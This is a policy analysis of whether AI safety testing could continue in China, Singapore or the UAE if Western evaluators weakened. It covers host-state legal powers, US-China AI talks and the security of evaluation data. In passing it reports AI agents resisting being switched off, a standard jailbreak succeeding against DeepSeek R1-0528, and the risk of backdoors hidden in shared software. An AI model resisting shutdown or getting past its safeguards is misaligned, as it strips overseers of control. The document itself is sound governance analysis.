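Singer and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the association existed mainly to represent China abroad and advise the government. Its website was only in English. It did no testing of its own, and although several members tested models, the quality of their tests was sometimes unclear. It appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute was set up with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The association's relationship with the government was vague, though an official of the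 National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has since confirmed that it has official backing. An association without paid staff is hard to defund, but it could not take over another institute's work.

By July 2026 the members had divided up the work, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Shanghai AI Laboratory was building systems for testing frontier models, and Tsinghua was working on international evaluation standards. A Beijing institute led by the scientist Zeng Yi was deciding which dangers to test for, including AI agents that act too independently. Triolo thinks foreigners were wrong to keep looking for one Chinese safety institute, because the Chinese government often spreads responsibility for a strategic technology across overlapping bodies.

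That arrangement might help the capacity survive, because no single budget line supports all the members and the others could carry on if one lost favour. But they all answer to the same party leadership, which could stop every one of them.

### Shanghai's tests

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The framework sets a yellow line for each risk as an early warning and a red line at which a developer should suspend development or release. The tests covered seven areas, including cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication.

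No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber-attacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the testers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. AI Frontiers considered the work a big step for China, which had previously done little work on deception or weapons, but judged the field there far less mature than in the US and Britain. Models have become much more capable since the tests, so the reassuring results on cyber-attacks are weak evidence about current models.

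The laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a platform that lets researchers compare open and proprietary models on hundreds of benchmarks. Because it trains large models itself, its engineers know how a model's behaviour can change with its settings and how a test can become useless once its questions leak into training data. Triolo calls the laboratory perhaps China's most technically capable evaluator.

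It also competes with the companies it would have to judge. There is little public evidence that it can demand an unreleased model from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that a bad result from its tests would affect a regulator's approval. The American and British institutes also depend on voluntary access, so the lack of legal power is less unusual than the conflict of interest.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments closely modelled on those of the Seoul summit. DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed the pledge the following July. By then, none of the Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and companies elsewhere had complied unevenly. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not disclose the results, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) by the Special Competitive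 Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank on technology competition.

### Whether the results would travel

Testing Chinese models protects people outside China. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and anyone can download their open-weight models. But that also means testers don't need to be in China. US government researchers could test DeepSeek's R1-0528 model from the United States, and found that a standard jailbreak got harmful answers from it 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American models.

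A site in China would become more valuable if Beijing restricted foreign access to Chinese models. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI, though developers told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop releasing model weights. Under strict controls, only people inside China could test the newest Chinese models before or soon after release, but the same controls might well stop them from sharing their findings.

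Published methods transfer between countries most easily, but standards can transfer too, and they can outlast the government that proposed them. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that, according to Chinese officials, the country has led work on 78 such standards. Of these, 29 cover general matters such as data governance, security and trustworthiness, and 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. Few of them seem likely to replace a Western team that tests whether models help with biological weapons or show signs of resisting control.

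Chinese evaluators would find it hardest to replace tests of unreleased American models. Anthropic already keeps its frontier models from Chinese-owned firms, and it has withheld one of them from the British institute. An American company would be very unlikely to send its next model to Shanghai, even if the testing centre in Washington closed.

Suppose, in the probability model, that a Chinese site is as steady as a Western one, with a 0.30 chance of failure and a correlation of 0.1 with the West. The chance of losing both is then 0.111, and the Chinese site survives a Western failure in 0.189 of all periods. Suppose that in half of those periods people need a test of an unreleased American model, which the Chinese site cannot get, and that in the other half they act on Chinese results 60 per cent of the time. The Chinese site is then usable in 0.3 of the periods when it alone survives,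 and the chance of having nothing usable is 0.243. This is better than having no second site (0.30) but worse than having a second Western one (0.216). To match a second Western site, people would have to act on the Chinese results almost nine times out of ten, instead of 60 per cent of the time.

Graylin suggests some ways to raise that figure without much trust on either side. Several people in Shanghai favoured an international standard for safety evaluation, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. Another proposal is for each country to recognise the other's tests and use the same categories for reporting incidents. It is modelled on a 1972 agreement that reduced the danger of accidents at sea between the American and Soviet navies while they remained enemies. If both sides had run the same tests for years, an American official could compare a new Chinese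 result with old ones. The two countries would have to set this up while both still had working evaluators, since it would be much harder after a collapse.

### From frameworks to fines

Chinese policy has gradually paid more attention to frontier risks. A Communist Party plenum in July 2024 called for a system of AI safety supervision. The party's Politburo heard of "unprecedented risks and challenges" at a study session in April 2025 and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that countries must keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control".

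In September 2026, China's main standards body published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, supervises that body. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the framework extends oversight to AI agents and open-source models. The framework is partly a response to recent incidents, including some in which agents resisted being switched off.

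A separate report on frontier risks, linked to the same regulator, appeared that month. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, wrote in the Financial Times in November that a reader could easily mistake it for an American or European safety memo. It covers risks from attacks on power, transport and health systems to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. It recommends evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards.

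Officials announced in November that they were preparing safety standards for AI systems, covering development through deployment. They also plan legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable in the reports. The standards could turn the September recommendations into routine duties for developers, but it is not yet clear how strict they will be.

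Chinese enforcement so far has concentrated on matters other than dangerous capabilities. For example, the regulator has punished apps including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for breaking rules on labelling AI-made content. At a conference in Shanghai, Graylin heard that frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance duty and largely leave loss of control out of their priorities, and that officials care most about politically sensitive content. Triolo, at the same conference, saw a major change in thinking about safety. Both accounts can be right, because Triolo was mostly describing research institutes, while Graylin was mostly describing companies and regulators.

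When Chinese authorities care about a harm, companies respond. Sacks describes new rules on companion chatbots, whose users might harm themselves, and says some firms removed their products from app stores rather than risk a violation. The Supreme People's Court ruled in September that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and property damage. If the government applied the same pressure to frontier risks, it could probably make developers quickly hand over models for testing.

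### The talks with Washington

China and the United States resumed official talks on AI in September 2026 as part of their economic consultations, according to China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

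The two published accounts are almost the same. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the channel along with items such as the loan of two giant pandas. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and says the two leaders agreed to use it, while the Chinese text keeps "AI". Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that foreign minister Wang Yi described the purpose as preventing misuse and abuse.

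Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained what would count as an incident or what each would have to tell the other. If an AI agent built in Hangzhou broke into an American hospital network, officials could use the channel to say that it was an accident, which might prevent retaliation. They would still need someone able to work out what the agent had done, and on the American side that would probably involve the weakened testing centre.

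Trump did not want the talks to produce limits on development. Beforehand he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He had called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would help only China. Beijing also opposed a slowdown. When the heads of American AI companies called for one in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a Cold War tactic.

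On 15 November, just before the next meeting, the US Department of Commerce's export control bureau announced limits on renting advanced American chips through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it also requires licences for five more countries. The rule could considerably affect Chinese developers because they still train most of their frontier models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in data centres abroad.

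Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen four days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted closer coordination on AI's security risks and that Trump favoured more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's report does not mention such an agreement. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

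The chip rule did not stop the meeting, but it may reduce Chinese safety work. Developers told Graylin that developers short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing. They have an interest in saying so, and more chips would help them build more dangerous models. Still, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips has to choose between testing its current model and training the next one, and it will often choose to train.

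### Promising signals or regime security

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate. In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Two months later, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos about reckless competition between countries. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, so it has reason to hope that China would join one.

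The statements are consistent and come from very senior people. Some of them predate the current talks by years, so Beijing did not invent its position to please Trump. But officials made many of them to foreign audiences, and China gave up nothing by making them. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the safety association largely because it wanted a seat in international discussions.

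SCSP sees a different motive. It says Chinese officials argue about speed and control, rather than speed and safety as Americans do. By control it means the party's hold on information and society. Its best evidence is an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) dates to 13 September. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security, which included fake videos of leaders that could set off unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership and tighter supervision of data, but no slowdown. SCSP accepts that some people in China study the risk of losing control of AI, but thinks they have far less influence than the security and industrial ministries.

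The regulator's priorities support SCSP's account. Sacks agrees that party control is central but objects to treating it as the only motive, partly because American opponents of regulation use that claim to block domestic rules. The September risk report is good evidence for Sacks's view, since a government concerned only with censorship would have little reason to write about superintelligence escaping control.

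Another explanation is that Chinese developers have not yet run into the worst problems. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worry Americans and suggested that its developers might need to go faster. If Xu is right, concern should grow as Chinese models improve, and a serious accident in China could speed this up. Beijing also suspects that safety talks are meant to hold China back. According to a column in Jewish World Review, a social media account tied to the state broadcaster warned of this before the September talks.

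China's motive for supporting safety research matters to a hedge mainly because it affects how long the work would last. If Beijing wants to gain standing abroad, its support could shrink once Western governments stop caring about safety, or grow if China sees a chance to lead. A fear of losing control at home depends much less on who governs in Washington, so a government with that motive might be a steadier host, but it would also be more inclined to have its evaluators work on political content.

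### Has Beijing moved independently?

The record since early 2025 allows a rough comparison, which was not possible for the effects of rivalry alone.

| Period | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Refuses to sign the Paris statement | Backs a new safety association, launched in Paris |
| April to June 2025 | Narrows its testing centre's remit | Politburo calls for monitoring and early warning |
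| August to September 2026 | Completes an unpublished framework for frontier models; Trump rejects limits | Publishes a new safety framework; foreign ministry rejects a slowdown |
| November 2026 | Testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing research | Announces life-cycle standards and legislation |

China added institutions and rules while the American government cut back, so the two countries' testing policies have changed fairly independently. Both governments oppose slowing AI development, and each cites the other as a reason. A Chinese evaluator would probably survive further American cuts, but China would be much more likely to abandon a limit on training large models, if it ever had one, after the United States abandoned its own.

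Four periods are far too few to estimate a correlation, and the first two fall within the same American retreat. Shared events also explain some of the overlap in 2026, when both governments, like Singapore's, were responding to AI agents that had misbehaved.

China also depends on the West for some of its safety ideas. Singer and colleagues trace this link partly to the British summit of 2023 and the institutes founded there. If Western research stopped, Chinese evaluators would keep the software and papers they already had, but they would have to find new kinds of dangerous behaviour themselves. They could build on the work of Zeng Yi's institute, which already studies catastrophic risks, and on Shanghai AI Laboratory's experience of testing large models.

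## State control over organisations that work in the country

A host government has four powers over a safety group on its territory. It can use licensing to decide whether the group may open, accept funding and stay. It can compel the group to hand over data or help officials. It can silence the group by blocking or punishing what it publishes. It can also hold the group's people by jailing them or barring them from leaving the country. Losing a licence ends the group's work there and counts towards host risk. Silencing mainly lowers usability, because nobody abroad can rely on test results that a ministry may have censored.

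| Power | China | Singapore | UAE | US and UK, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License | Police registration and a Chinese sponsor for foreign non-profits | Registration as a company, charity or society | Licence from a ministry or free zone | Charity registration, tax status, visas |
| Compel | Legal duty to help the intelligence services | Orders for information in investigations | Broad security powers, little outside review | Warrants and some secret demands for data |
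| Silence | Censorship; limits on sharing software flaws | Correction and blocking orders | Prison for spreading false news online | Secrecy laws and gag orders |
| Hold | Detention in security cases; exit bans | Detention without trial | Long detention in security cases | Immigration detention, espionage charges |

The states differ more than the table shows, most of all in how often officials use these powers on researchers and in who can overrule those officials.

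### Permission to work in China

China's police ministry drafted the law on foreign non-profits that took effect in January 2017, according to NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law*. The law makes the police the registration authority and bars foreign groups from political activities, according to the translation published by Asienhaus. A group that wants an office must have existed abroad for at least two years and needs the consent of a Chinese "professional supervisory unit", according to the text published by ICNL, a centre for non-profit law. This sponsor is usually a government body. Officials can later cancel an office's registration if its activities are "no longer permitted due to other reasons", in the wording of China Development Brief's *English Translation of China's New Law on Overseas NGOs*.

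Under Article 9 of the law, translated in ChinaFile's *Law of People's Republic of China Administration of Activities of Overseas*, a foreign group that has neither registered an office nor filed a temporary activity may not fund anyone's activities in mainland China. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) adds that Chinese organisations and individuals may not accept such funds. A Californian foundation therefore can't send a grant to a safety group in Beijing without first registering or filing. Article 53 leaves exchanges between universities, and between science and engineering institutes, to other rules, so two computer science departments can work together much more easily.

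Foreign groups had 611 registered offices in China in July 2022, according to ChinaFile, and 728 in March 2026, according to Morgan Lewis, after the most new registrations in five years. But ChinaFile's *Six Months In* (2017) found that most of the early registrants were trade bodies and few worked in sensitive fields. Beijing has not said whether it would treat foreign research on loss of control of AI as a technical subject or a sensitive one.

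The government did cite the law against one well-known researcher, Michael Kovrig, a Canadian analyst at the International Crisis Group. State security officers detained him in Beijing in December 2018, and the foreign ministry pointed out that his employer had not registered. China held him for more than 1,000 days. He was detained nine days after Canada detained a Huawei executive at the request of the United States, and China freed him when she was allowed to go home, so registration would probably not have prevented his detention.

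The National Intelligence Law, also from 2017, requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Officials do not publish how often they rely on it. The effects of a narrower rule are better documented. Since September 2021, nobody in China may pass an undisclosed software flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker, and makers must report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. Late that year, an Alibaba engineer found Log4Shell, a serious flaw in software used across the internet, and told the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it. If an evaluator in Shanghai found that a model could discover such flaws, it could not freely send the details to London.

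### Permission to leave China

On 3 June 2026 Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American citizen who runs a think tank on Myanmar, as he arrived in Yunnan province. Human Rights Watch's *Research Is Not a Crime* (2026) reports that an academic institution had invited him and that the foreign ministry accused him of espionage. The think tank's *Statement on the Wrongful Detention of U Min Zin* (2026) says he came only for an academic workshop. NPR's *China arrests a U.S. scholar with a history of Myanmar activism* (2026) reports that China has detained Americans on national security charges in only a few known cases in recent years.

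Min Zin's institute studied China's dealings with Myanmar since the 2021 coup, which is very different work from testing chatbots. But even rare detentions matter to a small office, because one could be enough to make all the staff leave. If an office has twenty staff, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being detained in any year, the chance of at least one detention over four years is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰, or about 8 per cent. If each person's annual chance is 1 in 10,000, it is under 1 per cent. The lower figure is probably more accurate for technical researchers from abroad, so detention would add little to a host risk of 45 per cent.

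Chinese staff are more exposed. A State Council regulation in force since 15 September 2026 lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. The text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) sets no fixed length for the ban and allows officials not to notify the person if doing so could affect national security.

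Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that the ban requires an actual violation, and that a person's job or employer is not enough. But they advise AI researchers to take particular care and check whether remote access or even a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the Singaporean political scientist Chong Ja Ian said that outsiders would learn how far the power reaches only from cases. Timewell (2026) had found no cases by 6 November.

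Informal limits may already go further than the regulation. Bloomberg reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that China had restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of the year. It said some executives' spouses and children now need permission even for short trips. If the same limits applied to evaluators, the people best placed to explain Chinese test results might be unable to travel to Singapore to explain them.

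Most exit bans have ordinary commercial causes. Harris Sliwoski's *China's New Supply Chain Security Rules Raise the Risks for Foreign Companies* draws on a lawyer's experience with more than two dozen bans and reports that they usually arose from an unpaid debt, a business dispute or a quarrel with a Chinese partner. A foreign research office that closed in a hurry and left bills unpaid could easily cause one.

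### Singapore's correction orders

Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021 lets the home affairs minister order internet platforms to block content that appears to come from a foreign influence campaign. The authorities can also designate people and groups as "politically significant" and make them declare foreign donations. A tribunal hears appeals against the minister's orders, and courts can review only the procedure. In 2024 the government designated a businessman, Philip Chan, and ordered platforms to block 95 accounts. Neither action targeted a research body. The home affairs ministry says the law does not cover foreigners who comment openly and under their own names. But the authorities could well designate a safety group that used American money to lobby Singapore's parliament.

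Under Singapore's 2019 online falsehoods law, any minister can order an author to post a correction beside a statement the minister considers false. The author may leave the original up and appeal to the High Court, but must post the correction in the meantime. Gov.sg (2023) records one such order, to the opposition politician Kenneth Jeyaretnam. A month later, the government blocked East Asia Forum, an academic website based in Australia, for failing to post a correction as ordered on an article about Singaporean politics.

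An evaluator could face the same treatment for reporting that a ministry's chatbot leaked data. Readers would still see the finding next to the government's objection, so this would harm the group's usefulness far less than a ban on publishing.

Singapore has also expelled a scholar without a trial. In August 2017 it cancelled the permanent residence of Huang Jing, a Chinese-born American professor of public policy, and accused him of working with a foreign country's intelligence agents. Huang denied the accusation, and the home affairs minister rejected his appeal. The government needed only its immigration law to expel him, and every candidate host has such a law.

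### The UAE and Matthew Hedges

Emirati law requires non-profits to have a licence and stay out of politics. The 2021 cybercrime law sets a minimum of a year in prison for spreading false news online. Financial free zones such as Abu Dhabi Global Market have their own commercial courts, which work in English, but federal criminal law still applies in the zones. An institute there could take a lease dispute to the zone's court, but that court would have no jurisdiction if a prosecutor treated the institute's research as espionage.

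Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student at Durham University, spent two weeks in the UAE in 2018 interviewing people about its security policy. The authorities arrested him at Dubai airport on 5 May, as he was leaving, and held him for more than six months, mostly in solitary confinement. On 21 November a court sentenced him to life in prison for spying, at a hearing that his family said lasted about five minutes. The president pardoned him five days later, after British protests, though officials still called him a spy.

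No other foreign academic's case in the UAE is as well known, but officials have taken milder measures several times. In 2012 they closed the local offices of two foreign political foundations, America's National Democratic Institute and Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation. In 2013 they turned away a London School of Economics researcher on his way to a conference, and in 2015 they barred a New York University (NYU) professor who had criticised the treatment of migrant workers. All of them worked on politics, security or labour. A team that tests AI agents for data leaks is in less danger, but it would face more risk if it began to study how the police use those agents.

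### The same powers in democracies

Western governments have also used such powers against researchers. In March 2025 American immigration officers arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an article in a student newspaper about the war in Gaza. In May the Department of Homeland Security withdrew Harvard's permission to enrol foreign students. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecuted several scientists over their links to China. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. The FBI can also demand certain customer records from companies by letter and forbid them to disclose the demand.

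In the American cases, people could turn to federal judges, whom the government did not control. One judge blocked the Harvard decision within a day, and another freed Öztürk after about six weeks. Hedges was released only after a pardon, and Kovrig only after a diplomatic bargain.

However, courts sometimes act too slowly to help. The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 ended when the Commerce Department chose to lift it. Six weeks in detention would also be enough to make other foreign researchers consider leaving. A group that fears the American executive therefore cannot count on American courts to keep it running, although its odds are much better than in Abu Dhabi or Beijing.

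### The Manus affair

A company can try to escape these powers by moving abroad. Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding, began at a Beijing company founded in April 2022. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, the founders formed a Singapore company around 2023, released Manus in March 2025, raised $75 million that spring in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, and moved the headquarters and core team to Singapore in mid-2025. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) adds that they dismantled their operations in China. On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, for a reported $2 billion or more.

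On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the sale complied with rules on export control, technology imports and exports, outbound investment, cross-border data transfers and cross-border mergers. In March officials called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the two could not leave the country afterwards, while their colleagues in Singapore kept working. Chambers is more cautious, because the Wall Street Journal reported that the founders were advised to stay but not formally banned from leaving.

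Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that on 27 April China's office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to revoke it. The office gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal. According to O'Melveny, China had never before used its security review rules to undo a completed deal.

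Separating the companies took about four months. In early June Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). That month Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August Manus warned users that it would delete some data created since the sale. Soon afterwards the Hong Kong Economic Journal, citing the Financial Times, reported that China planned to let the founders travel and that Xiao expected to return to Singapore. Manus became independent again on 1 September, after Tencent and other early shareholders bought it back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus formally resumes independent operation* (2026).

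China could enforce the order without police in Singapore because the founders were in Beijing. Xiao also still held 28 per cent of the original Beijing company in early 2025. The order referred to the Manus "project" and named no company. Chambers reads this as a sign that officials looked at where the technology and team came from and gave little weight to the registered address. O'Melveny similarly warns that any AI venture with Chinese origins may remain within Beijing's reach.

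Singapore did not stop the order. Its Ministry of Trade and Industry told parliament in *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach* (2026) that no state may enforce its laws in Singapore without consent, but that companies should obey the laws of the places where they operate. The ministry also promised to help foreign authorities with investigations where Singaporean law allows. The consent requirement does not protect founders from pressure once they have travelled home.

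Other governments also impose decisions on foreign companies. Chambers compares the case with TikTok, whose Chinese parent the United States forced to give up control of the app's American business, and with the European Commission's 2001 veto of a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell. In the TikTok case, Congress published its reasons and the Supreme Court heard the company's challenge. Chambers, which presents a Chinese lawyer's view, argues that talks would normally come before a Chinese prohibition, so the order probably did not come as a surprise. The published decision does not show whether officials held such talks.

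The affair suggests that a safety group that relocates faces more risk from the state it leaves than from the one it moves to. Americans who move a non-profit from San Francisco to Singapore still have US passports, families in the United States and often donors there. Washington could use these ties to put pressure on them, though it would have less reason to than Beijing had over a $2 billion company. The risk is greater for a group founded by Chinese researchers. China has since added rules that let officials review transfers of assets abroad and order investors to give up their shares, according to The Jerusalem Post.

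A group has the best chance of escaping a state's control if its founders, money and technology never depended on that state. A new institute in Singapore, with Singaporean directors and staff, would be much less dependent on the United States than an American institute that moved there.

### Who closed the foreign campuses

Foreign universities and think tanks have worked under governments like these for decades. Their record gives some idea of the risk from a host government, as long as it's clear who ended each arrangement.

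| Body | Host state | Years | Who ended it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale-NUS College | Singapore | 2013–2025 | Host side: National University of Singapore (NUS) | Merger into a larger college |
| Carnegie Moscow Center | Russia | 1994–2022 | Host side: justice ministry | Unspecified breaches of Russian law |
| Texas A&M at Qatar | Qatar | 2003–2028 (planned) | Home side: university regents | Regional instability; focus on Texas |
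| MIT's partnership with Skoltech | Russia | 2011–2022 | Home side: MIT | Invasion of Ukraine |
| NYU Abu Dhabi | UAE | since 2010 | Nobody | |

NUS announced the end of Yale-NUS in August 2021, using a clause that let either partner withdraw in 2025. Yale said it would have liked to continue. The education minister told parliament that the college had raised less money than planned. Some students and staff suspected a political motive, partly because the college had cancelled a short course on dissent in 2019. Yale's own inquiry found no government interference in that cancellation. Funding and a preference for a larger college are enough to explain the closure, but Yale could not have prevented it whatever the reason.

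Russia gave the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, no such notice. In April 2022, six weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, the justice ministry cancelled the registration of Carnegie's Moscow centre and 14 other foreign groups on the same day. The centre had operated for 28 years, which shows that a long record may not protect a research body once its host country goes to war.

Cases where the pressure came from the home country are worse for the hedge. Texas A&M's regents voted 7 to 1 in February 2024 to close the Qatar campus, a month after an American research group had accused Qatar of gaining access to sensitive research through the university. Texas A&M denied the accusation, and its regents gave other reasons for the closure. The Qatari side wanted the campus to stay. In January 2025 the University of Michigan ended a partnership of about twenty years with Shanghai Jiao Tong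 University, under pressure from a congressional committee over national security. American politics affected both partnerships while the hosts were still willing to continue. A foreign branch of a safety group could fail in the same way, during the years when it was meant to replace capacity at home.

MIT also ended its partnership with Skoltech, the research university it had helped to found near Moscow, but it did so because of the host state's actions. It withdrew the day after Russian forces entered Ukraine. Skoltech kept working without MIT, and the Shanghai university also still exists. A local institution can therefore outlive the partnership that built it, even if its former partner no longer wants the results.

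Closure rates by type of regime would be more useful than a few famous cases, but they would mislead if they ignored how long campuses had been open. Suppose 10 of 100 campuses in autocracies have closed, and 15 of 100 in democracies. If the campuses in autocracies have been open for eight years on average and those in democracies for sixteen, the yearly closure rates are 1.25 per cent for autocracies and 0.94 per cent for democracies, which makes the autocracies the riskier hosts despite their fewer closures.

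Universities also tend to open campuses where a government invites them and pays, so the autocracies in any such count are the friendliest ones. Many campuses close because they enrol too few students, a problem a safety institute would not have. The University of New South Wales shut its Singapore campus in 2007 after one term, with 148 students enrolled of the 300 it had expected. Some surviving campuses may have lasted because their staff avoided sensitive subjects, in which case the survival rate overstates how much useful capacity remains.

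### Contracts, money, copies and exits

A written guarantee helps most against a partner that changes its mind. NYU has a promise of academic freedom for its Abu Dhabi campus, and teaching there has continued through several disputes. But the promise did not bind the border officials who kept an NYU professor out of the country in 2015. A safety institute would want the right to publish test results after a fixed delay without anyone's approval, and outside arbitration if the host objects, though neither would stop a security service from interfering. In China, no contract can remove the duty to help the intelligence services, which is one reason to keep the most dangerous findings out of the country.

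Outside funding reduces the host state's leverage over an organisation. In 2006, Singapore's research agency closed a Johns Hopkins biomedical division by ending its funding, after complaining that the division had missed its recruitment targets. But foreign funding exposes an organisation to politics in its donors' home countries and to the host's rules on foreign influence. NYU Abu Dhabi depends on funding from the Abu Dhabi government and has lasted more than fifteen years, so host funding doesn't always lead to closure. However, host funding makes it harder for outsiders to believe a report that clears a company the host owns. An endowment held in a third country would avoid the problems of host and foreign funding better than yearly grants from either source.

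An organisation that keeps copies of its work abroad can preserve most of what matters if it loses its local office. Carnegie lost its Moscow office but kept its scholars' research and many of the scholars, and in 2023 it opened a centre in Berlin to continue the work. A safety group should work out on its first day which data it may lawfully keep abroad, because China restricts the export of "important data" and a team already under investigation will not be able to choose what to keep.

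Leaving a country takes longer than most groups expect. Hungary passed a law in April 2017 that threatened Central European University's right to teach in Budapest, but the university did not move most of its teaching to Vienna until 2019. The EU's highest court ruled against the law in 2020, too late to bring the university back. A notice period can give an institute time to leave. If a host must give two years' notice before closing an institute, the institute can still cover a two-year gap in Western capacity even after the host has turned against it.

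Local employees are the hardest part of an exit plan. In March 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained its five Chinese employees for about two years. Local researchers may be unable to leave the country, whereas a foreign director can usually fly home and start again. A group that hires local researchers therefore needs to agree in advance who will pay their lawyers and salaries if the office closes, and which work it will never ask them to do.

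## Security: what could leak and what could be misused

A safety group abroad may hold published methods, unpublished findings about models, and access to the models themselves. The security risk of placing the group there depends mostly on which of these it holds.

### What a host government would gain

Published methods include papers, test questions and software such as Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation tool. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several national institutes, several independent evaluators and Shanghai AI Laboratory already use Inspect. Because the tool is already public, a host government gains nothing from another copy, but it may benefit from having people in the country who know how to use it, because it can hire them.

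Unpublished findings are worth more. An evaluator may know a working jailbreak for a popular model, or have a list of unpatched software flaws found by a model. An intelligence service could use the jailbreak to write attack code until the developer fixed it. In June 2026 the US government cut off every foreign user of two models over a suspected bypass, which suggests how much governments value such a finding. Its value falls once the developer fixes the fault, but notes on how a model helped someone grow a dangerous virus could stay useful for decades.

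Model weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training, are the most valuable thing that could leak. Anyone with a copy can run the model indefinitely and retrain it to remove its safeguards without the developer seeing. Outside testers usually get only online access, sometimes with the safeguards relaxed, which the developer can monitor and cut off. But they could still ask the model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Just Security adds that the answers may contain technical information that American law controls.

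China would gain most from weights or distillation, since its companies compete with the American developers. The UAE trains its own Falcon models and will have enough chips to run a copied American model on a large scale. Singapore builds no frontier models and would mainly want access to protect its own networks.

### Joint research between rivals

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, name four dangers of joint safety research. It might make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways. It might help the rival more than the home side. It might expose secrets unrelated to AI, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. It might also let a partner do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

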